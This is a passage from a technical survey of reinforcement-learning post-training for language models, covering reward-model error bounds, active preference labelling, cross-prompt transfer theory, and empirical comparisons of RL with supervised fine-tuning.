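where V(θ) is the covariance of the features across the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If the responses vary in every direction of feature space, the gradient is zero only at θ = θ*, and a finite set of prompts is enough to recover the exact optimum. That is possible because exact linear rewards contain no noise.

With fewer prompts, the features may never vary along some directions, so training can't determine the weights for those directions. Li and colleagues handle this with a feature-coverage condition, which requires the directions that do vary in training to account for the features of any prompt and response, except for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/m.

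The guarantee depends mainly on this condition. Where the gradient is zero, the remaining error θ* − θ is perpendicular to every direction that varied in training. It can therefore affect a response's score only through the remainder, so the implied reward is wrong by at most order 1/m on every prompt, including prompts outside D. The condition fails if a new prompt involves a feature that never varied in training, such as converting cups to grams in the flour question. Zhao and colleagues' assumption that D² is finite fails in the same case.

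The bound's constant can also be very large. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of features, but it grows as the smallest positive variance in V shrinks. With a weak KL penalty, that variance can be tiny because the optimal policy is almost deterministic and its responses hardly vary. Li and colleagues also prove versions of the bound for gradient methods. To keep the 1/√m rate, full gradient ascent needs about m² steps and stochastic gradient ascent about m⁴, or about 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps for 10,000 prompts.

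Simulations with 24 and 32 features matched the predicted rate, but Li and colleagues did not test a language model. Real reward models are linear only in their last layer. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction, which adds a single linear output to a language model's internal representation (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B) and trains the whole network. The features therefore change during training, but the theorem assumes they are fixed.

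### Choosing which prompts to label

Human comparisons are expensive, so a developer with a large pool of prompts may be able to label only a few, usually drawn uniformly at random. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that uniform sampling can leave the learned policy with a suboptimality gap that doesn't shrink as labels are added, as long as the number of labels stays far below the size of the pool.

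The example has N prompts with two possible responses each, and the first response is better on every prompt. Two features determine the reward. On all prompts but one, the two responses differ only in the first feature. On the remaining prompt, the better response is worse on the first feature but has a higher reward because of the second.

A uniform sample of T labels misses the unusual prompt with probability (1 − 1/N)^T. If the sample misses it and the labelers always choose the better response, the fitted reward puts all its weight on the first feature and is higher for the wrong response to the unusual prompt. Das and colleagues set the rewards so that both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. For 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, this bound is 90%, and the reward lost on the unusual prompt is log 9,999 ≈ 9.2.

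The result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is only about 0.0009. A developer who cares about average reward on D can mostly ignore the result, but it matters to one who worries about a rare kind of request where a wrong answer does serious harm. The average-case bounds of Zhu, Li and their colleagues don't guarantee good performance on such requests.

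The proposed alternative, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses the prompt and pair of responses for which the current reward estimate is most uncertain. In the example, one label on an ordinary prompt reduces uncertainty about the first feature, so APO chooses the unusual prompt next. Das and colleagues prove that APO's worst-prompt gap falls as 1/√T, but the bound also contains the square root of a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. In their example, that factor is about N², or 100 million for 10,000 prompts, so the guarantee is vacuous at the label budgets where they prove uniform sampling fails. APO does well there because of how it chooses prompts, which the bound doesn't capture.

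APO also deliberately makes the labelled prompts differ from D. The prompt factor of Tang and colleagues penalizes any such difference because it assumes the reward model's error could be on any prompt. With a linear reward, a label on an unusual prompt reduces the error on every prompt that shares its features, so a deliberately unrepresentative sample can be better than a representative one.

Das and colleagues tested a batch version of APO on two small models. With GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model fitted to 5% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one fitted to a random 40%. With Gemma-2B and single-turn dialogues, policies trained on equal numbers of comparisons won 60% of the time when APO chose the comparisons and 40% when they were chosen at random. Das and colleagues had deliberately filled the dialogue training set with close comparisons, where random selection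 does badly. Automatic scorers supplied the judgements in both tests. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten papers on choosing comparisons to label. Several of them adapt D-optimal design, a classical method that selects the observations expected to shrink the range of plausible parameters the most.

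## How training on one prompt changes answers to another

The training objective doesn't constrain the model's answers to prompts outside the training data, but training on the rice question can still change those answers because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

The change can help or hurt. The flour question, like the rice question, requires scaling a quantity in proportion to the number of people, so a model that has learned to scale every number in a recipe will get it right. The same model will get a third question wrong: "Rice for 4 people takes 12 minutes to boil. How long does rice for 10 take?" It will answer 30 minutes, but the correct answer is still about 12.

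### The effect of a single update

Suppose the training algorithm updates the model on response y to prompt x, with learning rate α and advantage A(x, y). Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, show that for small α the log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ changes by about

α · A(x, y) · [∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)]

The term in brackets is the dot product of two gradients, which is large when the same parameters affect both responses in the same way. If it is positive, rewarding y also makes y′ more likely, whether y′ is right or wrong. Rewarding a rice answer that multiplies 300 by 2.5 could therefore raise the probability of both the correct flour answer and the 30-minute answer.

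Nguyen and colleagues looked for such effects while training small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They sampled four responses per problem from the base model and tracked the log-probability of the correct ones during training. These responses became less and less likely, even as average accuracy on four benchmarks rose. Training on some problems may have damaged the model's ability to solve others, or the model may have replaced its old correct solutions with differently worded ones. Checkpoints with larger drops in log-probability also tended to lose more Pass@128, which is stronger evidence of damage.

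### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

The gradients change after every update, so the formula above can't predict the result of a whole training run. Cheng and colleagues derive a formula that can, for a simplified policy that first picks a strategy z from a fixed list and then produces an answer y:

π(z, y|x) = π(z|x) · π(y|x, z)

The probability of strategy z is proportional to exp(θ_z · φ(x)). Here φ(x) is a fixed vector of features of the prompt, and training adjusts the weights θ_z. The feature overlap between a new prompt x′ and a training prompt xᵢ is

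c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′) · φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

Write π₀ for the policy before training and π_t for the policy at time t. The theorem states that

π_t(z|x′) ∝ π₀(z|x′) · ∏ᵢ [ π_t(z|xᵢ) / π₀(z|xᵢ) ]^c(x′, xᵢ)

This holds because each gradient step changes θ_z by a combination of the training prompts' feature vectors. If those vectors are orthogonal, a change in a strategy's score on xᵢ carries over to x′ multiplied by c. The scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so multiplying a change in score by c raises the corresponding probability ratio to the power c.

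Suppose a model can answer recipe questions by scaling the number in proportion or by leaving it unchanged. It starts with probability 0.5 on each strategy for every question, and training on the rice question raises the probability of scaling to 0.9 on that question. The odds of scaling therefore rise from 1 to 9. On a new prompt with c = 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to √9 = 3, so the probability of scaling becomes 0.75.

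If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate on the flour question rises from 0.5 to 0.75. On the boiling question, where only the second strategy is valid, its success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The overlap is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from overlap alone whether training helps.

The starting probabilities on the new prompt matter too:

| Overlap c | Probability of scaling, starting from 0.5 | Probability of scaling, starting from 0.1 |
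|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model that already leaves the boiling time unchanged 90% of the time drops only to 75% at c = 0.5.

With several training prompts, their effects on a new prompt are multiplied together. Cheng and colleagues also work out where training ends up as the KL penalty goes to zero. Each strategy has a total, which is the sum of the new prompt's overlaps with the training prompts on which that strategy is valid. Only the strategies with the highest total remain on the new prompt, and they keep their original proportions relative to each other.

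Suppose 60 training prompts reward scaling the number and overlap with the boiling question by 0.02 each, while 10 reward leaving the number unchanged and overlap by 0.1 each. The total is 1.2 for scaling and 1.0 for leaving the number unchanged, so the success rate on the boiling question goes to zero. With β = 0.1 instead, the odds of scaling rise only by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the success rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.12.

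### What the theorem assumes

The training prompts' feature vectors have to be orthogonal, or at least linearly independent. LLaMA 7B's internal representation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 prompts can have linearly independent features. Cheng and colleagues trained their models on 48,000 problems, so the feature vector φ would need far more than 4,096 entries.

Real features are also far from orthogonal. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports that the final-layer features of different samples had a mean cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Orthogonal features would have a similarity of 0.

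If the feature vectors are correlated but linearly independent, a version of the formula holds with each c replaced by a regression coefficient, which is the weight on that training prompt when we fit the new prompt's features as a linear combination of the training features. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.6. With one training prompt, the weight is 0.6. With 100, each weight is about 0.01 and they sum to 0.99, so the log-odds on the new prompt change by nearly the average of the changes on the training prompts. The model would then apply general patterns from the training set to every new prompt, with little distinction between prompts about flour and prompts about boiling times.

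The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed. Tomihari splits the gradient dot product into a part that depends on the current features and a part that depends on how training changes them. Cheng and colleagues' strategy model contains only the first part. If no two feature vectors have a negative dot product, the first part always favours the rewarded token most, whatever the context. Rewarding "75" in the rice answer would then also favour "75" in the flour answer. Tomihari argues that effective learning must therefore rely on the second part.

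Finally, the theorem covers only which strategy the model chooses. To get success rates, Cheng and colleagues assume that training does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new prompt. This assumption rules out the possibility that better arithmetic learned from the rice question helps with the flour question, although that is one of the more obvious ways for training to transfer.

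### Gains and losses outside mathematics

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems, then tested both on 14 benchmarks from other domains. Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores before and after training for seven of the benchmarks.

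| Benchmark | Task | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Calling tools in a set format | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA | Questions within a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
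| WildGuardTest | Refusing the right requests | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

With 5,000 coding problems added to the training mix, Qwen reached 72.1% on ACPBench but dropped to 20.6% on ToolUse and 56.7% on IFEval.

The theorem is compatible with these results, because the same training problems can push two models in opposite directions if their features and initial preferences differ. But the results are weak evidence for the theorem. Cheng and colleagues did not measure any overlaps or determine which strategies were valid on each benchmark, so the theorem would have fit the reverse pattern equally well. A proper test would estimate the overlaps first and use them to predict which scores will fall.

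In one example, a ToolUse prompt asks for five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made a single correct tool call. After training, it made the same call, then invented further turns of the interaction and repeated the call, which the scorer marked wrong. This looks like a habit carried over from somewhere else. In another example, from a benchmark on detecting false statements, the trained model accepted a wrong claim about which of two magazines was older. It answered only "No", so we can't tell whether it chose a bad strategy or carried out a good one badly.

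Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to imitate 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. Qwen then got worse on ten of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on all of them. They explain this by saying that reinforcement learning supports every strategy that earns a reward, while imitation supports only the strategies in the examples. That may be part of the reason, but both imitation-trained models scored 0.0% on the false-statement benchmark, where each answer is just yes or no. Guessing should score higher, so the models probably gave answers that the scorer couldn't read.

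### Identical questions under two labels

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and format, which makes it hard to say why a score fell. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* by using the same multiple-choice science questions for training and testing conditions, with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front.

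They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct on 1,500 example transcripts, which mixed two policies in equal parts:

- Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B.
- Bob refuses under label A and answers correctly under label B.

Every response began with the policy's name. After this stage, the model responded under either label as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

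They then trained the model with GRPO on 480 prompts, all with label A. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and giving a name earned no reward. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to 0 under label B. The model now responded as Alice almost every time, so it refused every question with label B. Training only on label B had the opposite effect. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model changed in the same way, with accuracy rising from 46% to 92% under the training label and falling from 44% to 0 under the other.

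If Alice's share doubles, accuracy under label A should also double, to 0.80, but it reached only 0.63. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to measuring accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, which exaggerates any small imbalance between the two names. In a preliminary run with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The model still knows the answers despite the drop under label B, since it answers the same questions under label A. In the terms of the theorem above, Alice and Bob are two strategies. The training and test prompts differ only in one letter of the label, so their overlap is probably close to 1, and the drop occurs because nearly all of the new preference for Alice carries over to prompts where Alice refuses.

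The setup is very artificial. Barzdukas and colleagues wrote both policies into the model, tied good answers under one label to refusals under the other, and included no policy that answers under both. The prompts state which condition applies, and the responses name the policy. The researchers don't expect natural failures to look much like this, and offer the experiment as proof that such failures can occur. It doesn't show how often training causes them in practice.

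It is still enough to show that a rising training reward does not guarantee good behaviour on closely related prompts. Alice earns exactly the same reward under label A as a policy that answers equally well under both labels, so more training data with label A would never separate the two.

### What a theory of transfer has to add

The contextual bandit description does not determine how the model behaves under label B when D contains only label A. Predicting this also requires the features that connect prompts, the base model's prior over behaviours, and the optimization dynamics.

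Gradient similarity averaged over the whole network can hide a conflict between tasks in one part of it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trained a model on ten algorithmic tasks in sequence and found that the tasks' gradients had positive cosine similarity on average, which fits the modest forgetting it observed. But in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the similarity between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero throughout joint training, and mathematics performance still dropped later.

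The prior determines which behaviours training can select from. In the two-label experiment, the model could in practice only become Alice or Bob, because the first fine-tuning stage had made other responses very unlikely. The distance a policy moves from its starting point only partly predicts how much performance it loses on other tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured this distance as KL divergence from the initial policy and found a correlation of 0.52 with the loss, which accounts for only about 27% of the variance.

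The training dynamics matter because many policies can earn the same training reward. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, on a synthetic task, policy gradient finds a reasoning method that works on problems of any complexity if the training data include enough simple examples. With too few simple examples, learning becomes intractable.

Training with a tiny KL penalty can give a different outcome from training with none. Suppose the two-label model had included a third policy, Carol, that answers under both labels, with starting probabilities of 0.3 for Alice, 0.2 for Carol and 0.5 for Bob. Assume all three know every answer. Accuracy under label B then starts at 0.7. If we train on label A with a KL penalty close to zero, the optimum removes Bob and keeps Alice and Carol in their original proportion, at 0.6 and 0.4, so accuracy under label B falls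 to 0.4. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, with no penalty, plain gradient ascent keeps increasing the ratio of Alice's probability to Carol's, because Alice started more likely. In this example the ratio grows without limit, so accuracy under label B falls towards zero. Accuracy under label A approaches 100% in both cases.

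## Measured performance on prompts unlike the training prompts

The theory does not establish whether reinforcement learning helps or hurts on out-of-distribution prompts, which are drawn from a different distribution than the training prompts. Most experiments on this question compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The results depend heavily on what changes between training and test.

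### New texts and instructions

Almost all early work on RLHF tested models on the same kind of prompts they had trained on. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. They also tested instruction-following models from the AlpacaFarm project on two new sets of instructions: AlpacaEval, which collects instructions from other public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, in which each prompt requires several steps.

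One study compared RLHF with SFT and with best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 outputs from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, with both familiar and new prompts. Higher scores don't guarantee a smaller generalisation gap, which here is the drop in performance from familiar to new prompts. The gap was about the same for all three methods on news articles and AlpacaEval. RLHF lost clearly less than SFT only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest test. Direct comparisons favoured RLHF slightly more, as its win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5% from familiar instructions to AlpacaEval.

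Best-of-16 beat RLHF on both Reddit posts and news articles, without any reinforcement learning. The reward model matched human preferences 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news, so some of RLHF's success on news may come from a reward model that transfers well. The reward model's transfer can't be the whole explanation, because RLHF beat best-of-16 on instructions.

The improvement came with a loss of diversity. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and found that RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT summaries, in both wording and meaning. According to the closed-form solution, a strong enough KL penalty should restore the SFT model's diversity, but increasing the penalty in these runs reduced both quality and diversity.

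The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) called the generalisation of RLHF models to new prompts impressive, but noted that the literature lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT scale.

### New rules and output formats

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules of the task between training and test. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks:

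- In a card game, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13.
- In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. In training, it answers with compass directions such as "northeast". In the test, it has to answer with turns such as "slightly left".

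The prompt always states the current rule. In separate tests, Chu and colleagues kept the rule and changed only what the model saw, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities. Reinforcement learning and SFT started from the same checkpoint and used equal compute. All scores below are percentages, and those for navigation under a new rule are calculated over individual steps.

| Change at test time | Task | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After further SFT |
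|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Rule | Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Rule | Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Rule | Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | Cards, as images | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | Navigation, with images | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is probably mostly due to output format. A model that still answers "northeast" when the prompt requires "slightly left" scores zero, however accurately it represents the route.

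The paper's title is also a bit too strong. The starting checkpoint had already gone through SFT and still got 80.8% of the steps right under the new rule. The damage came from continuing SFT for a long time on a single rule, so stopping earlier might have avoided most of it. Matching compute across methods probably makes the damage worse, because SFT doesn't have to generate responses and can use its whole compute budget for updates.

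The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on letting the model revise its answers after a verifier commented on them. With up to ten verification steps, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new card rule by 5.99 percentage points. With one step, the setting closest to a contextual bandit, the gain was 0.48 points.

The results of reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, every run on the card game failed because the base model gave long, rambling responses from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore accuracy under the new rule.

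### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and twice with SFT. The SFT examples were correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, written with or without its extended "thinking" mode. They tested the models on other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical questions) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions within a conversation. The table averages the four benchmark scores in each group.

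| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, with thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, without thinking | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Most of the improvement in other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored 10.7% and all three trained models scored between 65% and 70%. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model on ACPBench, so the low score here probably reflects the prompt format or the scoring, and the trained models may mainly have learned to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the average is 36.6% for the base model, 37.5% and 35.7% for the two SFT models, and 46.2% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning still has an advantage but SFT no longer shows any real transfer.

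The two studies also got different results on instruction following. On IFEval, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the score slightly, from 69.2% to 70.0%, while Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered the score by 6.6 points. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT had a much larger effect than either of these changes, cutting the score to about 42%.

Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 public models. Their Transferability Index divides a model's average relative gain in another area by its average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had a higher index than SFT models, which often had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks. The sign of the index is informative, but its size can be misleading. In the controlled experiment, the SFT model without thinking scored 741.5 on other reasoning, compared with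 79.6 for the reinforcement learning model, largely because the SFT model had gained little in mathematics.

### Harder problems and new problem structure

Huan and colleagues trained their SFT models to imitate another model, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data source. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing GRPO with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains the model to imitate its own successful responses.

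In one experiment, a small transformer was pre-trained from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols using rules such as "dff" becomes "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. Problems of difficulty 1 can be solved within this limit by applying one rule at a time. Each further level of difficulty makes the rule-by-rule solution exceed the limit by one more step, so the model has to save tokens, for instance by combining several rules into one rewrite. Training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the test went up to 5.

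The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 test problems at difficulties 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each. RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off. GRPO continued to improve and eventually solved these problems reliably within 16 attempts.

The difference comes from how the two methods treat invalid shortcuts. The reward checks only the format and the final symbol, so a successful response can contain a rewrite that breaks the rules. RFT copies the whole response, including the mistake. GRPO also uses the failures. If a particular rewrite appears in k⁺ of n successful responses and k⁻ of the G − n failed ones, its total advantage is proportional to

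k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose 4 of 16 responses succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The rewrite's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. RFT trains on the four successes, two of which contain the rewrite.

Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits. The shortcuts the model learned carried over to new variables and to one type of simplification it had never needed in training.

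Reinforcement learning can also teach a model a good method that the model abandons on harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function's code and an output string, and asked for several inputs that produce that output. One function returns the absolute differences between neighbouring digits, so 20, 31 and 42 all produce 22. The model can work backwards from the output (derivation) or guess complete inputs and check them (enumeration).

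After training with a variant of GRPO on 18 functions, the model scored about 91% on six new functions of the same kind and used derivation 85% of the time. When the prompt asked for three to six solutions instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%. But on functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, accuracy fell to 6%, and the model used derivation only 48% of the time. In most failures, the model kept guessing in a loop until it hit the token limit.

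All six length-changing functions in this test also use arithmetic modulo 5, which does not appear in the descriptions of the training functions. Some of the drop may therefore come from unfamiliar calculations rather than the change in length.

Pang and Wang partly fixed this by replacing half of the training problems with functions that have exactly one valid input for each output. These problems look less like the test, which asks for several solutions, but they make guessing much less rewarding. For example, if 50 of 10,000 possible inputs are valid, 200 random guesses have about a 63% chance of finding at least one, compared with 2% if only one input is valid.

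| Average of three runs on length-changing functions | Accuracy | Use of derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Original training problems | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half replaced by one-solution problems | 21.7% | 93.3% |

Accuracy on the familiar kind of problem hardly changed. Pang and Wang attribute the improvement mainly to the change of strategy, but that can explain only part of it. Derivation succeeded at most about 11% of the time in the original runs, even if it produced every correct answer. At that rate, using it 93.3% of the time would give an accuracy of about 10%, so the new training mix must also have helped the model derive answers correctly.

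Adding a wider variety of many-solution functions did not help. Raising the share of one-solution problems to three quarters made the model use derivation even more but lowered its accuracy, because it made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few solutions. None of these runs used a KL penalty, so we don't know whether one would have preserved the better strategy.

### Which results hold across models

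The best-supported finding is that reinforcement learning on mathematics damages a model's other abilities less than imitating a teacher's mathematics solutions does. Cheng and colleagues found this in both Qwen and Gemma, and an audit by Huan and colleagues supports it across several model families. The audit is weaker evidence because the public models it compares differ in training data and starting point as well as in training method.

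It is much less clear whether reinforcement learning on mathematics improves performance on other tasks, since Gemma got worse on most of the other benchmarks Cheng and colleagues tried.

Kirk and colleagues found some support for their summarization results beyond LLaMA. They repeated the experiment with OPT models of five sizes, and at the largest size best-of-N again outperformed RLHF, which outperformed SFT. Chu and colleagues tested only one Llama model.

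Pang and Wang's main results also come from one model, which they chose to make the failure visible. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned too little, reaching 27.1% on familiar problems, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. This choice is sensible for a demonstration, but it doesn't show how common the failure is.

Results on public mathematics benchmarks are also uncertain because the base model's pre-training data may include the questions (a later section covers tests for this). The synthetic problems used by Pang and Wang and by Abdulsalam and colleagues largely avoid this. None of the experiments in this section changes only the wording of a prompt, so they don't show how well the models perform on paraphrased prompts.

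### Does reinforcement learning transfer better because it moves the model less?

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on responses it generated itself. One explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage, from Shenfeld and colleagues' *RL's Razor*, is that on-policy training changes the model less and so disturbs fewer of its other abilities.

The KL divergence makes this more precise. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability p₀, and write π_correct for the reference model with its incorrect responses filtered out. For any policy π that always answers correctly,

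KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log(1/p₀) + KL(π ‖ π_correct)

Every such policy must move at least log(1/p₀) from the reference model, and only π_correct moves exactly that far. Ideal reinforcement learning updates from the reference model approach π_correct, while SFT moves the model towards whatever the examples contain.

On the rice question, the filtered policy's divergence is log 4 ≈ 1.39, as before. Suppose only one in ten of the reference model's correct answers multiplies 300 by 2.5, but all of a teacher's answers do. A policy that imitates the teacher perfectly has an additional divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.30, for a total of 3.69, even though both policies always answer correctly.

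This helps explain why imitating a teacher can be so damaging, but not why GRPO beat RFT in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment. RFT also trains on the model's own correct responses and, in the ideal case, approaches the same filtered policy.

Direct measurements give mixed support to the idea that models do better on other tasks when training changes them less. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed token probabilities less than SFT did, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. On non-reasoning tasks, the models' internal representations shifted by 36.9 after reinforcement learning, 38.2 after SFT with thinking and 113.7 after SFT without thinking. The reinforcement learning model averaged 53.2%, while the SFT model with thinking averaged 21.1% despite a nearly equal shift. The SFT model without thinking scored 29.0%, higher than the other SFT model, although its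 representations had shifted about three times as far.

A small change in a model's behavior on the training prompts can greatly reduce its performance on other prompts. In the two-label experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, the switch to answering almost always as Alice corresponds to a divergence of about log 2 ≈ 0.69 under the training label, half that of the filtered policy in the rice example. Yet the model lost all its accuracy under the other label.

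## Training on a few prompts or with wrong rewards

The bounds for new prompts tighten as the number of training prompts grows, and they assume that the reward carries some information about which responses are good. Two experiments from 2025 seem to contradict this. In one, a model trained on a single mathematics problem did about as well on new problems as a model trained on more than a thousand. In the other, a model improved greatly with rewards assigned by coin flip.

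### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. One of their problems is about wind on a sail. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind speed, and at 8 miles per hour it is 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The task is to find the wind speed that gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70, so the dataset's answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong.

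Each training batch contained 128 copies of the problem, with eight sampled responses per copy, so the model produced 1,024 responses to it at every step. The algorithm was GRPO with a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. The table gives the percentage score on MATH500 (500 competition-style problems) and the average percentage score across six mathematics benchmarks.

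| Training set | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| One geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| The geometry and wind problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Wang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best test scores from each run, which inflates the scores of all the trained models. The differences between those models mean little, since the standard error on 500 questions is about 2 points.

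They chose the two problems by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking each by how much the model's accuracy on it varied during the run, so the selection required the full dataset. But the choice of problem mattered little. Of the 14 problems they report individually, including several from the bottom of the ranking, 12 raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The other two still raised it by 18 and 9 points, although the first had a wrong label and the second was so hard that the model almost never earned a reward.

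Test scores kept rising after the model had learned to solve its one training problem. Training accuracy levelled off before step 100 in both single-problem runs, but the six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Late in training, the model's responses to the wind problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages. Its responses to test problems remained readable, and it still scored 74% on MATH500.

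Training could still have an effect because some groups contained failures. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails at least once in 7.7% of groups of eight responses, or about ten of the 128 groups in each step. In a group with one failure, the failed response has an advantage of −2.65 and each correct response has an advantage of +0.38. The entropy bonus also keeps the responses varied. Without it, Wang and colleagues saw limited improvement after about step 150.

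### How much of the gain came from the reward

Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the wind problem with parts of the loss removed and with different answers marked as correct.

| Parts of the loss | Rewarded answer | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay and KL penalty | none | 39.0 |
| Policy gradient | 12.8 | 71.8 |
| Entropy bonus | none | 63.4 |
| All four | 12.8 | 74.8 |
| All four | 12.7 | 73.4 |
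| All four | 4 | 57.0 |
| All four | a number the model never guesses | 64.4 |

They conclude that the policy gradient is the main cause of the improvement. This distinguishes the result from "grokking", in which a network generalizes long after memorizing its training data and weight decay plays a large part.

In the last row, the model never gives the rewarded number, so every reward is zero and the policy gradient vanishes, but the score still rises from 36.0% to 64.4%. About 28 of the 39 points gained with the full loss and the answer 12.8 were therefore available without any information from the reward. The score was lower when the rewarded answer was 4, which the model can learn to give, than when every reward was zero.

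The reward also contained very little information. Before training, 6.3% of the model's answers were 12.8, so learning that this is the accepted answer provides log₂(1/0.063) ≈ 4 bits. Another 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70, which is more accurate but doesn't match the label. Four bits are at most enough to help the model choose among ways of answering that it already has, and too few to specify how to solve 500 other problems.

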